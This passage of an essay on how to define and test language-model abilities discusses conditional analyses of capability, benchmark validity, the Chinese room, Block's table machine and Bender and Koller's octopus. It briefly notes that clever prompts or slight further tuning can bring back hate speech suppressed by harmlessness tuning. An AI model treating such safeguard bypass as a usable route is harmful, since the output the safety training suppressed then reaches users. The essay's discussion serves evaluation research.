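The five solutions were not memorised, since nobody had published a solution to any of the five problems before the models' training data ended. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that the solutions may still be new arrangements of known techniques. One proof, of a conjecture from 1962 about networks, is short and works by counting the same set of objects in two ways, which is a standard method. Bloom considers another proof the most difficult of the five and expects mathematicians to need some time to work out how it relates to earlier research. Astra's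 four proofs about sums and primes seem to contain three different arguments, so Astra was at least not repeating a single argument.

If all this counts as extending existing patterns, then so does much of what mathematicians publish, and we learn little about models' limits from the claim that they "only" do this. To make the claim testable, its proponents would have to name in advance some problems that no extension of existing patterns could solve.

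The results also don't show which stage of training gave Astra this ability. Epoch AI tested finished models and gave them algebra software and a library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Testing what reinforcement learning contributed would require running Astra's base model on the same problems a very large number of times, with the same tools and checker. If any attempt produced a valid proof, that proof was already a possible output before reinforcement learning. If none did, the base model might still produce one with more attempts, because, as Qu notes, no finite number of samples can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one.

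## A definition of ability: succeeding reliably when trying

GPT-6 Astra proved one of Erdős's conjectures in two of four attempts, and the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 usually added correctly once its prompt contained a solved sum. Whether either model "can" do its task depends on what "can" means. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) try to define ability in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, borrowing from an old debate about what it is for a person to be able to do something. Roughly, they hold that a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed when trying. It is hard to say what "trying" means for a program that may have no intentions.

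### What a tester has to decide first

Testing whether a model can add two-digit numbers requires queries, a success condition and background conditions. A query is one instance of the task, such as the pair 23 and 34. The success condition states what counts as doing it correctly, here giving the answer 57. The background conditions are everything else the tester sets, such as the wording of the prompt, the way the program splits text into tokens, and the method for picking each token from the probabilities.

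A prompting strategy turns a query, such as the pair (23, 34), into text that a model can process. The text might be "What is 23 + 34?", or the same question preceded by five solved sums. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters and architecture, so they treat the prompt as a background condition, and adding the five sums doesn't change which model is being tested. Tuning changes the parameters and so produces a different model, with its own abilities. They regard this way of identifying models as largely a convention, chosen because it suits how researchers test them. If every test of a system included the same hidden instructions, one could reasonably count those instructions as part of the model.

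The queries and the success condition must also fit the ability people care about, a requirement called construct validity. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether a man can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Testing him on Yuan vases would give only weak evidence unless Yuan and Ming vases are similar. Tests of the same ability should also agree with one another, and a test should resemble the conditions of use. If a model will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, the test should include many such reviews. Harding and Sharadin don't define an ability as a score on a fixed benchmark, because the right test depends on the use.

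Benchmarks often fall short of these requirements. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. Nearly half tried to measure something whose definition was contested or missing, and fewer than one in six used any statistical test to support their comparisons.

### Lucky successes and excusable failures

Harding and Sharadin require reliable success over a range of queries, because a single success may be luck. They describe an imaginary program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It will occasionally get a sum right, but nobody would say that it can add. The philosopher Anthony Kenny made the same point with a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. Harding and Sharadin don't set a percentage, because the right threshold depends on the task. For a harmful task such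 as writing hate speech, even one success may be a concern.

A failure can mislead too. Kevin may misjudge a vase in bad light without having lost his skill. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the distinction to models by defining competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. In their view, researchers often use the distinction to question a model's successes but rarely to excuse its failures. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) cautions that a test which underestimates a model is not quite what Chomsky's school of linguistics meant by the distinction.

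One of Millière and Rathkopf's examples is a grammar experiment by Hu and Frank (2024). Researchers can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or check which one the model gives a higher probability. Models often did better on grammar when measured by their probabilities than by their answers. To answer, a model must also be able to judge sentences on request, which it may be unable to do even if it has learned the grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a base model may favour the right answer to a psychological test in its probabilities even when it cannot answer in the required format.

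It isn't always clear which demands are part of the task. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models could match average human performance on analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) used a shuffled alphabet, saw the scores drop, and concluded that the models had no general competence in analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool for running code.

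*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out a capacity when there is other good evidence for it. That seems right, but if testers may blame any failure on some extra demand of the test, no result could count against a model. Testers who blame a demand should have to remove it and show that the model then succeeds.

### When the prompt contains the answer

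If failures in some conditions are excusable, a natural definition is that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds in *some* background conditions. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis, and they think most machine-learning researchers use it, usually without stating it. By this definition, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 can add if its 73% accuracy when shown one solved sum counts as reliable.

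The orthodox analysis fails because a model can give right answers without doing the task. Harding and Sharadin's example is the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model correctly answers 57, but only by following the instruction. This prompt alone doesn't satisfy the orthodox analysis, because it would fail for almost any other sum. But a prompting strategy can be any rule for turning queries into text, so a tester could add each pair of numbers beforehand and write the total into the prompt. A model that can only copy would then get every sum right, and so would be able to add according to the orthodox analysis.

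Real cases are harder to spot. Language models before GPT-3 did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues (2019) showed that one of these models, Google's BERT, relied largely on shortcuts, such as classifying the second sentence as following from the first when it mostly reused the same words. BERT scored lower on sentences where these shortcuts give the wrong answer. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect.

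### A test for trying

Harding and Sharadin exclude such cases by adding a condition. A model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it succeeds reliably across queries *whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task*. They call this the conditional analysis of model abilities. They call the italicized condition "trying" for short, but their argument doesn't depend on whether a model tries in the way a person does.

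They judge an explanation by its predictions. If a model is adding, its answer should change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording does. One would expect answers like these:

| Prompt | Original answer | 23 becomes 24 | "+" becomes "plus" | Is the model trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| The same, after "Whatever I ask, output 57" | 57 | 57 | 57 | No, the numbers make no difference |
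| The same, after an order to output a random number between 50 and 60 | 57 | 53 | 60 | No, the answer changes with the wording |

One change of each kind isn't enough. A model guessing at random among the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60 would pass about 8% of the time, by giving an answer other than 57 after the first change and 57 after the rewording. With three rewordings instead of one, it would pass less than once in a thousand tries.

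A model can be trying to add even when its answer is wrong. A model that always forgets to carry will say that 98 plus 45 is 133. If its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording of the question, it is trying to add and failing, which is evidence that it lacks the ability. A model that replies with another worksheet question isn't trying to add, so its reply isn't evidence for or against the ability.

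A model that multiplies instead of adding would also pass this simple version of the test. Its answer to 23 plus 34 would be 782, which would change to 816 if 23 became 24 and would stay the same if the question were reworded. Harding and Sharadin say that testers must look for changes that distinguish the task from others the model might be doing instead. For example, testers could replace 23 + 34 with 24 + 33, which has the same sum but a different product. A model that adds should give the same answer to both, so the test should require a new answer only when the correct answer changes.

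Changing a test helps detect a shortcut only if the change makes the shortcut fail, as McCoy and colleagues' changes did with BERT. *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites Harding and Sharadin's remarks on competence with approval, and argues that shortcuts cannot explain consistent success across varied circumstances.

### The evaluation protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure:

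1. Decide what counts as success and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, for example prompts with and without examples.
3. Run every query through the model under each set.
4. Use a test chosen in advance to decide which outputs are attempts at the task, and discard the others.
5. Grant the ability if the model reliably succeeds on its attempts under at least one set of conditions.

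Suppose a base model receives 1,000 sums and responds to 400 of them with further questions instead of answers. Of the 600 attempts, 570 are right. The model scores 57% by ordinary marking and 95% by this procedure, which counts only the attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn that the result becomes less trustworthy as the share of discarded responses grows, and they advise caution about a model that tries only on a narrow range of queries.

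The procedure also suggests what different techniques do. In their view, worked examples in a prompt help mainly by getting the model to attempt the right task, while chain-of-thought prompting makes its attempts more likely to succeed. Tuning on human preferences mostly changes how often a model attempts something. A model tuned to be harmless produces much less hate speech, but clever prompts or a little further tuning can bring it back, which suggests that the model kept the ability. This argument about refusals doesn't extend to all reinforcement learning. The letter-puzzle model described earlier was already attempting its puzzles before reinforcement learning, which gave it a set of shortcuts.

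Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models by testing each one under the conditions that suit it best. HELM, a large evaluation project from 2022, instead used the same prompts for every model, on the grounds that prompts are part of the user's behaviour. Using identical prompts shows which model does better with them, which may be what a buyer wants to know, but it may miss an ability that one model shows only with a different prompt.

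Comparisons with people raise the same problem. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people beat language models at grammatical agreement in deeply nested sentences. Millière and Rathkopf report that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the task. When Lampinen (2023) added a few examples to the prompt, the models matched or beat the people.

### Tennis players, red candy and refusals

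Philosophers usually start from the simple conditional analysis, under which people can do whatever they would do if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) traces the idea to David Hume and notes that it gives the right answer in most ordinary cases. But the analysis has well-known counterexamples, two of which matter for language models.

The first problem concerns a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have made the putt if she had tried, but she presumably had the ability. One reply distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court has the general ability to serve, but she has the specific ability only when she also has a racket, a ball and a court. The golfer may likewise have the general ability to make such putts without having been in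 a position to make this one. Harding and Sharadin's analysis avoids the problem by requiring reliable success rather than success every time. Jaster (2020) similarly proposes that people have an ability if they succeed in a large enough share of the relevant situations in which they intend to.

Harding and Sharadin apply the distinction to models too. If a perfect filter in a product blocks every harmful output, the model keeps its general ability to write hate speech but has no specific ability to do so in that product. A model can also have a specific ability without the general one. A man who has memorised an auctioneer's stock can detect every forgery in it without being able to detect forgeries in general. Similarly, a model that has memorised the answers to a company's hundred standard questions may be as useful to that company as a model with the general ability.

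The other counterexample, known as the Lehrer-Chisholm objection, is more serious. Keith Lehrer (1968) imagined someone with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would succeed, since nothing physically stops him, but the aversion prevents him from choosing to. On the simple analysis, he can take a sweet, but most people would say that he can't.

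A model could be in the same position. Suppose tuning worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say it had lost the ability. But it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case it has the ability under their definition. They are unsure whether this conditional is definitely true or false, since "trying" means so little here. In practice, a tester would discard every output as a non-attempt and have nothing to score.

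They suggest a repair from Mandelkern and colleagues (2017), who require that the person have some "practically available" action that would bring about the result if the person tried to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't explain why taking a sweet is available to most of us but not to Lehrer's man. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin can explain this by saying that an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as doing it. Someone still has to decide how likely is likely enough, as researchers do when they choose k in pass@k.

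### Measuring more than a yes or no

Voudouris and colleagues argue that a single score can't measure an ability. They compare ability to the fragility of a glass, which is measured by finding the force that breaks it. To measure a model's ability, a researcher should first identify what makes the task harder, then vary it and record how often the model succeeds. For addition, this could be the number of digits. With many examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 got all the two-digit sums right and 80% of the three-digit ones, which gives two points on a curve of success rate against number of digits.

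An average over mixed questions hides this curve. Voudouris and colleagues imagine people who have no theory of heat and want to measure a cup of tea. They dip in some chocolate, a few unlabelled glass tubes and each other's hands, see a reaction in five of eight cases, and conclude that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would score higher, but the number also depends on which objects they use.

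They also criticise a more refined method, item response theory, which estimates a model's ability θ and a question's difficulty b together from a table of right and wrong answers. The chance of success is e^(θ − b)/(1 + e^(θ − b)), so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty gets it right half the time. But a difficult question here is just one that many of the tested models got wrong, so adding better models to the table can change the estimates for the old ones, even though the old models haven't changed.

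Voudouris and colleagues separate capabilities, which depend on a task's demands, from propensities, which depend on incentives. A model's refusal to give instructions for a bomb may be no evidence of how difficult the chemistry is for it. They agree with Harding and Sharadin that testers must specify what they are testing, but they think no single choice is right for every purpose. The bare model, the model with its usual instructions and the whole product are different systems, just as a glass differs from a glass in a padded box.

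In their conditional analysis, Harding and Sharadin look for one set of conditions in which the model succeeds, while Voudouris and colleagues study how success varies across conditions. The second approach is more informative, but only for tasks whose difficulty someone can measure independently of the model's scores. This is easy for addition, but Voudouris and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows which features make mathematical problems in general hard for language models.

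Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, is concerned with broader words such as "reasoning". He considers three theories of what makes a test valid:

- On the causal theory, the ability must really exist inside the system and cause the scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too hard to establish for language models at present.
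- On the inferential theory, evidence must support the conclusions that people draw from the scores. He objects that this gives little help in saying what "reasoning" is.
- On the nomological theory, which he prefers, an ability gets its meaning from its relations to other abilities. A test is valid if its scores are related to other scores as the theory predicts.

In people, psychologists expect reasoning scores to correlate with scores for working memory and several other abilities. Someone who hears that a model "reasons well" will probably expect the same correlations. If they don't hold for models, the word "reasons" is misleading even when the score is accurate. Freiesleben would start with the network of correlations established for people, while accepting that the network for language models may differ. Adding two-digit numbers hardly needs such a network, since it is clear what counts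 as doing it. But the network supplies much of the meaning of "reasoning", which Harding and Sharadin take as given in the first step of their procedure.

### One model under several definitions

A hypothetical base model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. It scores 26% without examples, about the same as guessing, and 71% with five examples in the prompt. After instruction tuning, it scores 78% without examples.

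| Definition | Does the base model have the ability? | Does the tuned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Better than chance without examples | No | Yes |
| Right at least 75% of the time in some conditions | Not in those tested | Yes |
| Emergent ability (2022 definition) | Only if smaller models lack it | Only if smaller models lack it |
| Emergent ability (2024 Bath and Darmstadt study) | No, the 71% counts as in-context learning | No, for the same reason |
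| Orthodox analysis | Yes, if 71% is reliable enough | Yes, if 78% is reliable enough |
| Conditional analysis | Depends on how it gets the 71% | Depends on how it gets the 78% |
| Curve of success against difficulty | One average can't show it | One average can't show it |
| Network of related abilities | Unknown without other scores | Unknown without other scores |

Suppose the test's writers tended to make the right option the longest, and the five examples lead the model to pick the longest option every time. Adding a few empty words to a wrong option would then change its answer. On the conditional analysis, the 71% is no evidence of the ability, because the model's outputs are not directed at answering the questions. The orthodox analysis would still grant the ability, as long as the questions the model gets in use had the same flaw.

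Suppose instead that the model knows the answers to some questions and guesses the rest. To score 71%, it must know about 61% of the answers, because a quarter of its guesses will be right. If its guesses change whenever the wording does, the test for trying will discard them. About 610 questions remain, all answered correctly, so the model appears perfectly reliable although it doesn't know the answers to the other 39%. This seems wrong, because a student who guesses at a hard question is still trying to answer it. Harding and Sharadin's warning about discarded outputs helps a little, since they would be less confident in this result. But the definition has no clear way to count not knowing as a failure.

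In their view, the 78% is a different model's score, so it can't directly show what the base model can do. If the tuning took very little computation, they would accept the score as indirect evidence that the base model already had the ability. They suggest using the amount of computation to measure how hard an ability is to elicit, or bring out. The gap between 71% and 78% is also weak evidence that tuning added anything, since more examples might close it.

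If a company sends users' questions to the base model without examples, its product scores 26%. The base model's general ability, if it has one, doesn't help those users until somebody changes the prompt.

### What the outputs leave open

Harding and Sharadin admit that their test for trying is hard to apply to some tasks. In translation, almost any change to a sentence changes the right answer, so there may be no harmless rewording. When a model has memorised a question, it is unclear how much a tester must reword it before the model stops answering from memory.

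A more basic limit is that several explanations can fit the same outputs, so the outputs don't determine which explanation is best. A model that has memorised the sums of all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100 would pass every test of two-digit addition. Harding and Sharadin could accept that it can add such numbers, since they say that someone who had memorised every Ming vase would be able to detect forgeries. Millière and Rathkopf would deny that it is competent at addition, because a table of stored sums doesn't help with a sum that isn't in it. The two views differ less than they seem to, because the first is only about adding numbers below 100, while the second is about addition in general.

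The difference between the definitions is clearer in an experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who trained small networks on a form of addition. A network could already contain a general method for the task while memorised answers still interfered with its outputs. Millière and Rathkopf count this as competence without performance. Under the orthodox and conditional analyses, the network can't yet do the task if no prompt or other background condition stops the interference.

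In such cases Harding and Sharadin recommend examining the model's internal states and changing them to see how the output changes. This could show whether a model is using a table or a method of adding. It is less obvious that it could show whether a model understands language or is only sensitive to which words tend to occur together. They give these as two capabilities that could produce the same behaviour in all conditions, so no behavioural test could separate them.

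Because people are prone to see minds where there are none, some scientists apply a stricter rule, that behaviour is not evidence of a cognitive capability unless some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) examines this rule. It implies that someone who knows the feature is absent should be no more confident in the capability after seeing the behaviour than before. Passing the addition test would not be evidence of the capability until a theory gave some reason to connect the two. The conditional analysis is more permissive, since it treats answers that change in the right way as evidence in themselves.

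Understanding may not be an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "ability" for powers to act. Being able to speak French is therefore an ability, but being able to understand it is not, because understanding a sentence isn't usually something one does. If understanding is not an ability, passing every test of ability in this section would not show whether a model understands.

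## Fluent text without meaning: the Chinese room and the octopus

Philosophers who deny that language models understand often accept that the models produce good text. They argue that good text isn't enough, because it could come from a system to which the words mean nothing. "Understand" has at least three senses in these arguments:

- *Grasp of meaning.* People understand the word "hamburger" if they know what it stands for.
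- *A usable model of the subject matter.* People understand a story about a restaurant if they can work out what it leaves unsaid, such as whether the customer ate.
- *Conscious comprehension.* Hearing a sentence in one's own language feels different from hearing one in a language one doesn't know.

In people these usually go together, but a student can know what every word in a physics problem means and still not know which way the pulley will turn.

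### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although this wasn't stated in the story, because it had a stored "script" of what happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories. The philosopher John Searle (1980) disputed this claim with a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*.

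Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room while people outside send in Chinese writing. A rulebook in English tells him which symbols to send back, based only on their shapes. He doesn't know that the writing includes a story and questions about it, or that the symbols he returns are the answers. The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running these rules as a program does nothing that he doesn't do, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either.

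The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle uses "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. In 1984 he gave a more general version of his argument against it. He argued that programs work only on the form of symbols (syntax), while minds have thoughts that are about things (semantics). Since syntax alone is not enough for semantics, he concluded, a program alone is not enough for a mind. He uses the room to support the claim that syntax is not enough, so the general argument is no stronger than the conclusion about the room.

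Searle accepted that machines can think, since he considered the brain a machine, and he thought it an open empirical question whether other materials could do what the brain does. His argument is about whether a system grasps meaning, not whether it has a usable model of a subject. When Schank wrote that his program understood a story, he meant that it could build a chain of causes representing what happened. The man in the room might build such a chain by following the rules, without knowing that the story is about a restaurant.

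### Could the whole room understand?

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also contains the rulebook, the stored symbols and his notes. The system as a whole understands Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a whole brain can understand English although no single neuron does.

Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't know that a certain symbol means "hamburger". He adds that if the right input, program and output were enough for understanding, his stomach might have to count as understanding something, because one can also describe digestion as information processing.

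This answer assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, nothing inside that person does. The philosopher Jack Copeland rejects this because parts of our brains may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball even if we can't. David Cole points out that if someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers won't be about Searle. If running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, that someone isn't Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese isn't evidence about whether they understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the virtual mind reply. It exposes a gap in Searle's argument, but it gives no reason to think that anyone in the room understands Chinese.

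Other critics distrust the intuition itself. Paul and Patricia Churchland imagine someone waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no light, and concluding that light can't be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to be visible. The Chinese room is slow too. Running GPT-3 by hand would take about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or roughly 350 billion operations. At one per second, each token would take about 11,000 years. Few people have reliable intuitions about a process this slow. But slowness doesn't obviously rule out understanding, and the philosopher Tim Maudlin denies that it matters.

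### Adding a camera and legs

Defenders of the robot reply concede that a program shut in a room can't know what "hamburger" means. They propose putting the computer in a robot that can see, move and eat, so that it could learn about hamburgers as a child does.

Searle replies that anyone who makes this argument already accepts his main point, that handling symbols is not enough. He also thinks the robot wouldn't help. Suppose some of the symbols entering the room come from a television camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs. He doesn't know this, and he only has more symbols to match. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this example doesn't show that every connection to the world would fail, since one that runs through a man with a rulebook may be the wrong kind.

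The robot reply matters for models that accept pictures as well as text. By Searle's reasoning, pictures don't help the model understand meaning, because they reach it as numbers. Someone who accepts the reply could see the pictures as a first connection between the model's words and the world.

Critics also question the step from "programs are formal" to "computers that run them have no meanings". David Chalmers parodies it by arguing that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and so following a recipe can't be enough to make a crumbly cake. A running program, like a cake in the oven, is a physical process with causes and effects. Searle responds that the same program could run on water pipes, so whatever the hardware contributes has nothing to do with the program. This response is persuasive if one already finds it absurd that a system of pipes could understand, but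 defenders of strong AI think a complex enough one could.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on whether the argument is sound. The researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt think it refutes the claim that any program that converses like a person *must* understand, but not the claim that some program *could*. That seems the fairest verdict, because the room shows at most that correct answers don't guarantee understanding.

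### Perfect scores change nothing

Searle assumed that the answers were as good as a native speaker's, so a model's benchmark scores and mistakes are not evidence for or against his argument. GPT-6 Astra's proofs of Erdős's conjectures don't change the argument, which he made when the best programs could only discuss restaurants. Better models have, however, weakened Robert Damper's 2001 objection that a program that could converse in Chinese was science fiction.

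A model's statements about itself don't help us tell whether it understands, either. In 2024 ChatGPT said that it understood English words, then agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. People have written thousands of papers about the argument, and a model that had learned to continue such discussions could produce either answer.

If real understanding makes no difference to behaviour, it is hard to explain why it evolved, since natural selection can favour only what affects an animal's behaviour or body. Searle's defenders could answer that evolution can produce one mechanism even when others would do the same job. Human blood, for example, carries oxygen with an iron-based protein, and octopus blood with a copper-based one. Understanding might likewise be the way human brains came to produce intelligent behaviour, even if other mechanisms could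 produce it too.

### Block's table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block reached a conclusion that is weaker than Searle's and harder to reject. He argued against the idea that intelligence is just a matter of behaviour, as in the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its typed replies from a person's.

Human judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. Anyone who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore removed the judge and considered the best behavioural definition he could construct, under which a system has conversational intelligence if it can give a sensible sequence of replies to any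 sequence of remarks.

Blockhead, the machine that looks up every reply in a stored table, meets this definition without any intelligence of its own. If that is right, no pattern of behaviour is enough for intelligence, and the way a system produces its replies matters. Block denies that this is prejudice against unfamiliar minds. He writes that it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because they processed information quite differently from us. Unlike Searle, he allows that some programs might work in the right way. He was also one of the first to argue for the systems reply. A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, defends the behavioural view by arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

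Nobody could build the table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 possible remarks of 20 words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't matter to Block, since he thinks a definition of intelligence should also be correct for imaginary machines. But GPT-3 is far too small to contain such a table, so it must produce most of its replies in some more compact way. That could still be a collection of shortcuts, and we can only find out by looking at how a particular model works.

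### An octopus on the telegraph line

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) base their argument on how language models learn. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which links the form to something outside language. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents (what speakers want to get across). Each pair (e, i) in M links an expression e to an intent i that it can convey, and understanding e means recovering i from it.

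Listeners do this using an expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same across contexts, and their knowledge of the situation. In "Never ask two China trips to the same party", the listener has to work out that "China trips" means people who have recently been to China.

A model that learns only to predict text receives the expressions but not the intents. Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn the relation between them, however much text it gets. In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and uses them to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

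Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. When A describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for B's opinion, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are. It sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often sent in reply to similar messages, and A may well be satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. But the octopus can't help when a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has.

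### Predicted failures

The octopus is eventually exposed, but Searle in his room never is. Bender and Koller hold that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, so evidence can count against their claim. GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they tried the bear emergency on it.

As a forecast about conversation, this now looks wrong, because chatbots routinely give usable advice in answer to such questions. But Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict text, and chatbots have had further training. Their argument explicitly excludes systems that also learn from data marking how pieces of text are related in meaning. Human rankings of answers arguably provide such information, as do programs that run a model's code and reward the model when the code works. The fairest test would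 therefore use a base model, which has been trained only to predict text.

Even a base model's training text may not be pure form. Bender and Koller also discuss a model trained on all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub. They argue that it can't learn what the programs do, because it is never shown the code running. Colleagues pointed out that such code includes unit tests, which list inputs with their correct outputs. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn meaning from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, but they count this as partial grounding, that is, a partial connection between words and what they are about. The web is also full of worked sums, exam answers and photo captions. If all of these count as grounding, the argument may be sound but apply to few real models.

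A similar problem arises with translation. Some systems learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller write that such systems would seem to contradict their conclusion if they became as accurate as ordinary translation systems. They then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. That may be true, but one could say the same about advice on bears or any other task that a text-trained system turned out to do well. To make their prediction testable, they would need to specify in advance which tasks require meaning.

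One such task is answering questions about a photograph, such as how many of the dogs are jumping. A model trained on text and unlabelled photos, with nothing to connect the two, should fail. Bender and Koller admit that this test is unfair, but say the unfairness shows what the training data lacks. However, a blind person who knows what "dog" means would also fail the test.

### Stochastic parrots

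The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru and two other researchers. "Stochastic" means involving chance. The phrase expresses the view that a language model strings together pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together in its training text, without reference to their meaning.

The part about chance is true by design, but it settles little, because one could also assign probabilities to a person's next word. Although the word "parrot" suggests copying, a model that writes new sentences doesn't refute the view, because the octopus also sends messages that nobody has typed before. The disputed claim is that meaning plays no part, and the experiment with invented languages by Zimmerman and colleagues is some evidence against it.

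### Meaning as a network

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in meaning. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role among other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of concepts that perception doesn't directly supply. A system that connects "prime number" to division, factors and proofs in the right ways would have much of that concept's meaning, and text contains many such connections.

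Piantadosi and Hill hold that one can tell whether a model has meanings only by examining how its internal states relate to one another. If they are right, Bender and Koller were wrong to judge this from training data.

The classic objection comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who observed that someone who knows no Chinese couldn't learn it from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition leads only to more Chinese. He called the difficulty of connecting symbols to things the symbol grounding problem. The web is a richer source than a dictionary, but more text doesn't remove every gap. A model can learn from text that most people's hearts are on the left, that the British drive on the left, and that left is the opposite of right. A mirror-image world where people used "left" for our right, and "right" for our left, would produce the same text. The relations between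 words therefore don't determine which side "left" is, although they are enough to answer almost any written question about it. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they claim only that models probably capture important aspects of meaning.

### Reference through other speakers

One could also say that a model's "left" means left because the people who wrote its training text meant left by it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend this kind of answer in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). They rely on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. In their example, Lucy has picked up the name "Peano" from other people. She has never met the mathematician, and her only belief about him is false. She still refers to him when she uses the name, because she got it from a community that uses it for him. A model trained on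 that community's writing might inherit the reference in the same way.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that this doesn't follow from externalism. Someone can intend to refer to Peano while knowing nothing about him, so Lucy's ignorance doesn't show that a speaker can refer to him without intending to, and a language model may have no intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated an objection of this kind. If intending to refer only requires a tendency to use a name as others do, models may have that intention, but if it requires wanting to communicate something, most sceptics will say that they don't.

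Mandelkern and Linzen's argument counters the claim that a model's words are about nothing, but it leaves open whether the model knows what they are about. The name "Peano" in a printed book refers to Peano, but nobody thinks that the book understands the name. Lucy also refers to him, although she couldn't answer a single question about him correctly.

### Grounding through training

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding. They argue that referential grounding matters most. It connects a model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers called vectors, to what they represent. In their view, the right causal history can provide this connection, even for some models trained only on text.

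Coconuts, for example, affect what people write about them, and that writing affects the model's parameters. Training on human preferences adds a more direct connection. If raters prefer the answer "coconuts float" because they have seen coconuts float, facts about coconuts help determine which internal states training preserves. Mollo and Millière think such training deepens referential grounding, though they say some models can achieve grounding in limited domains without it.

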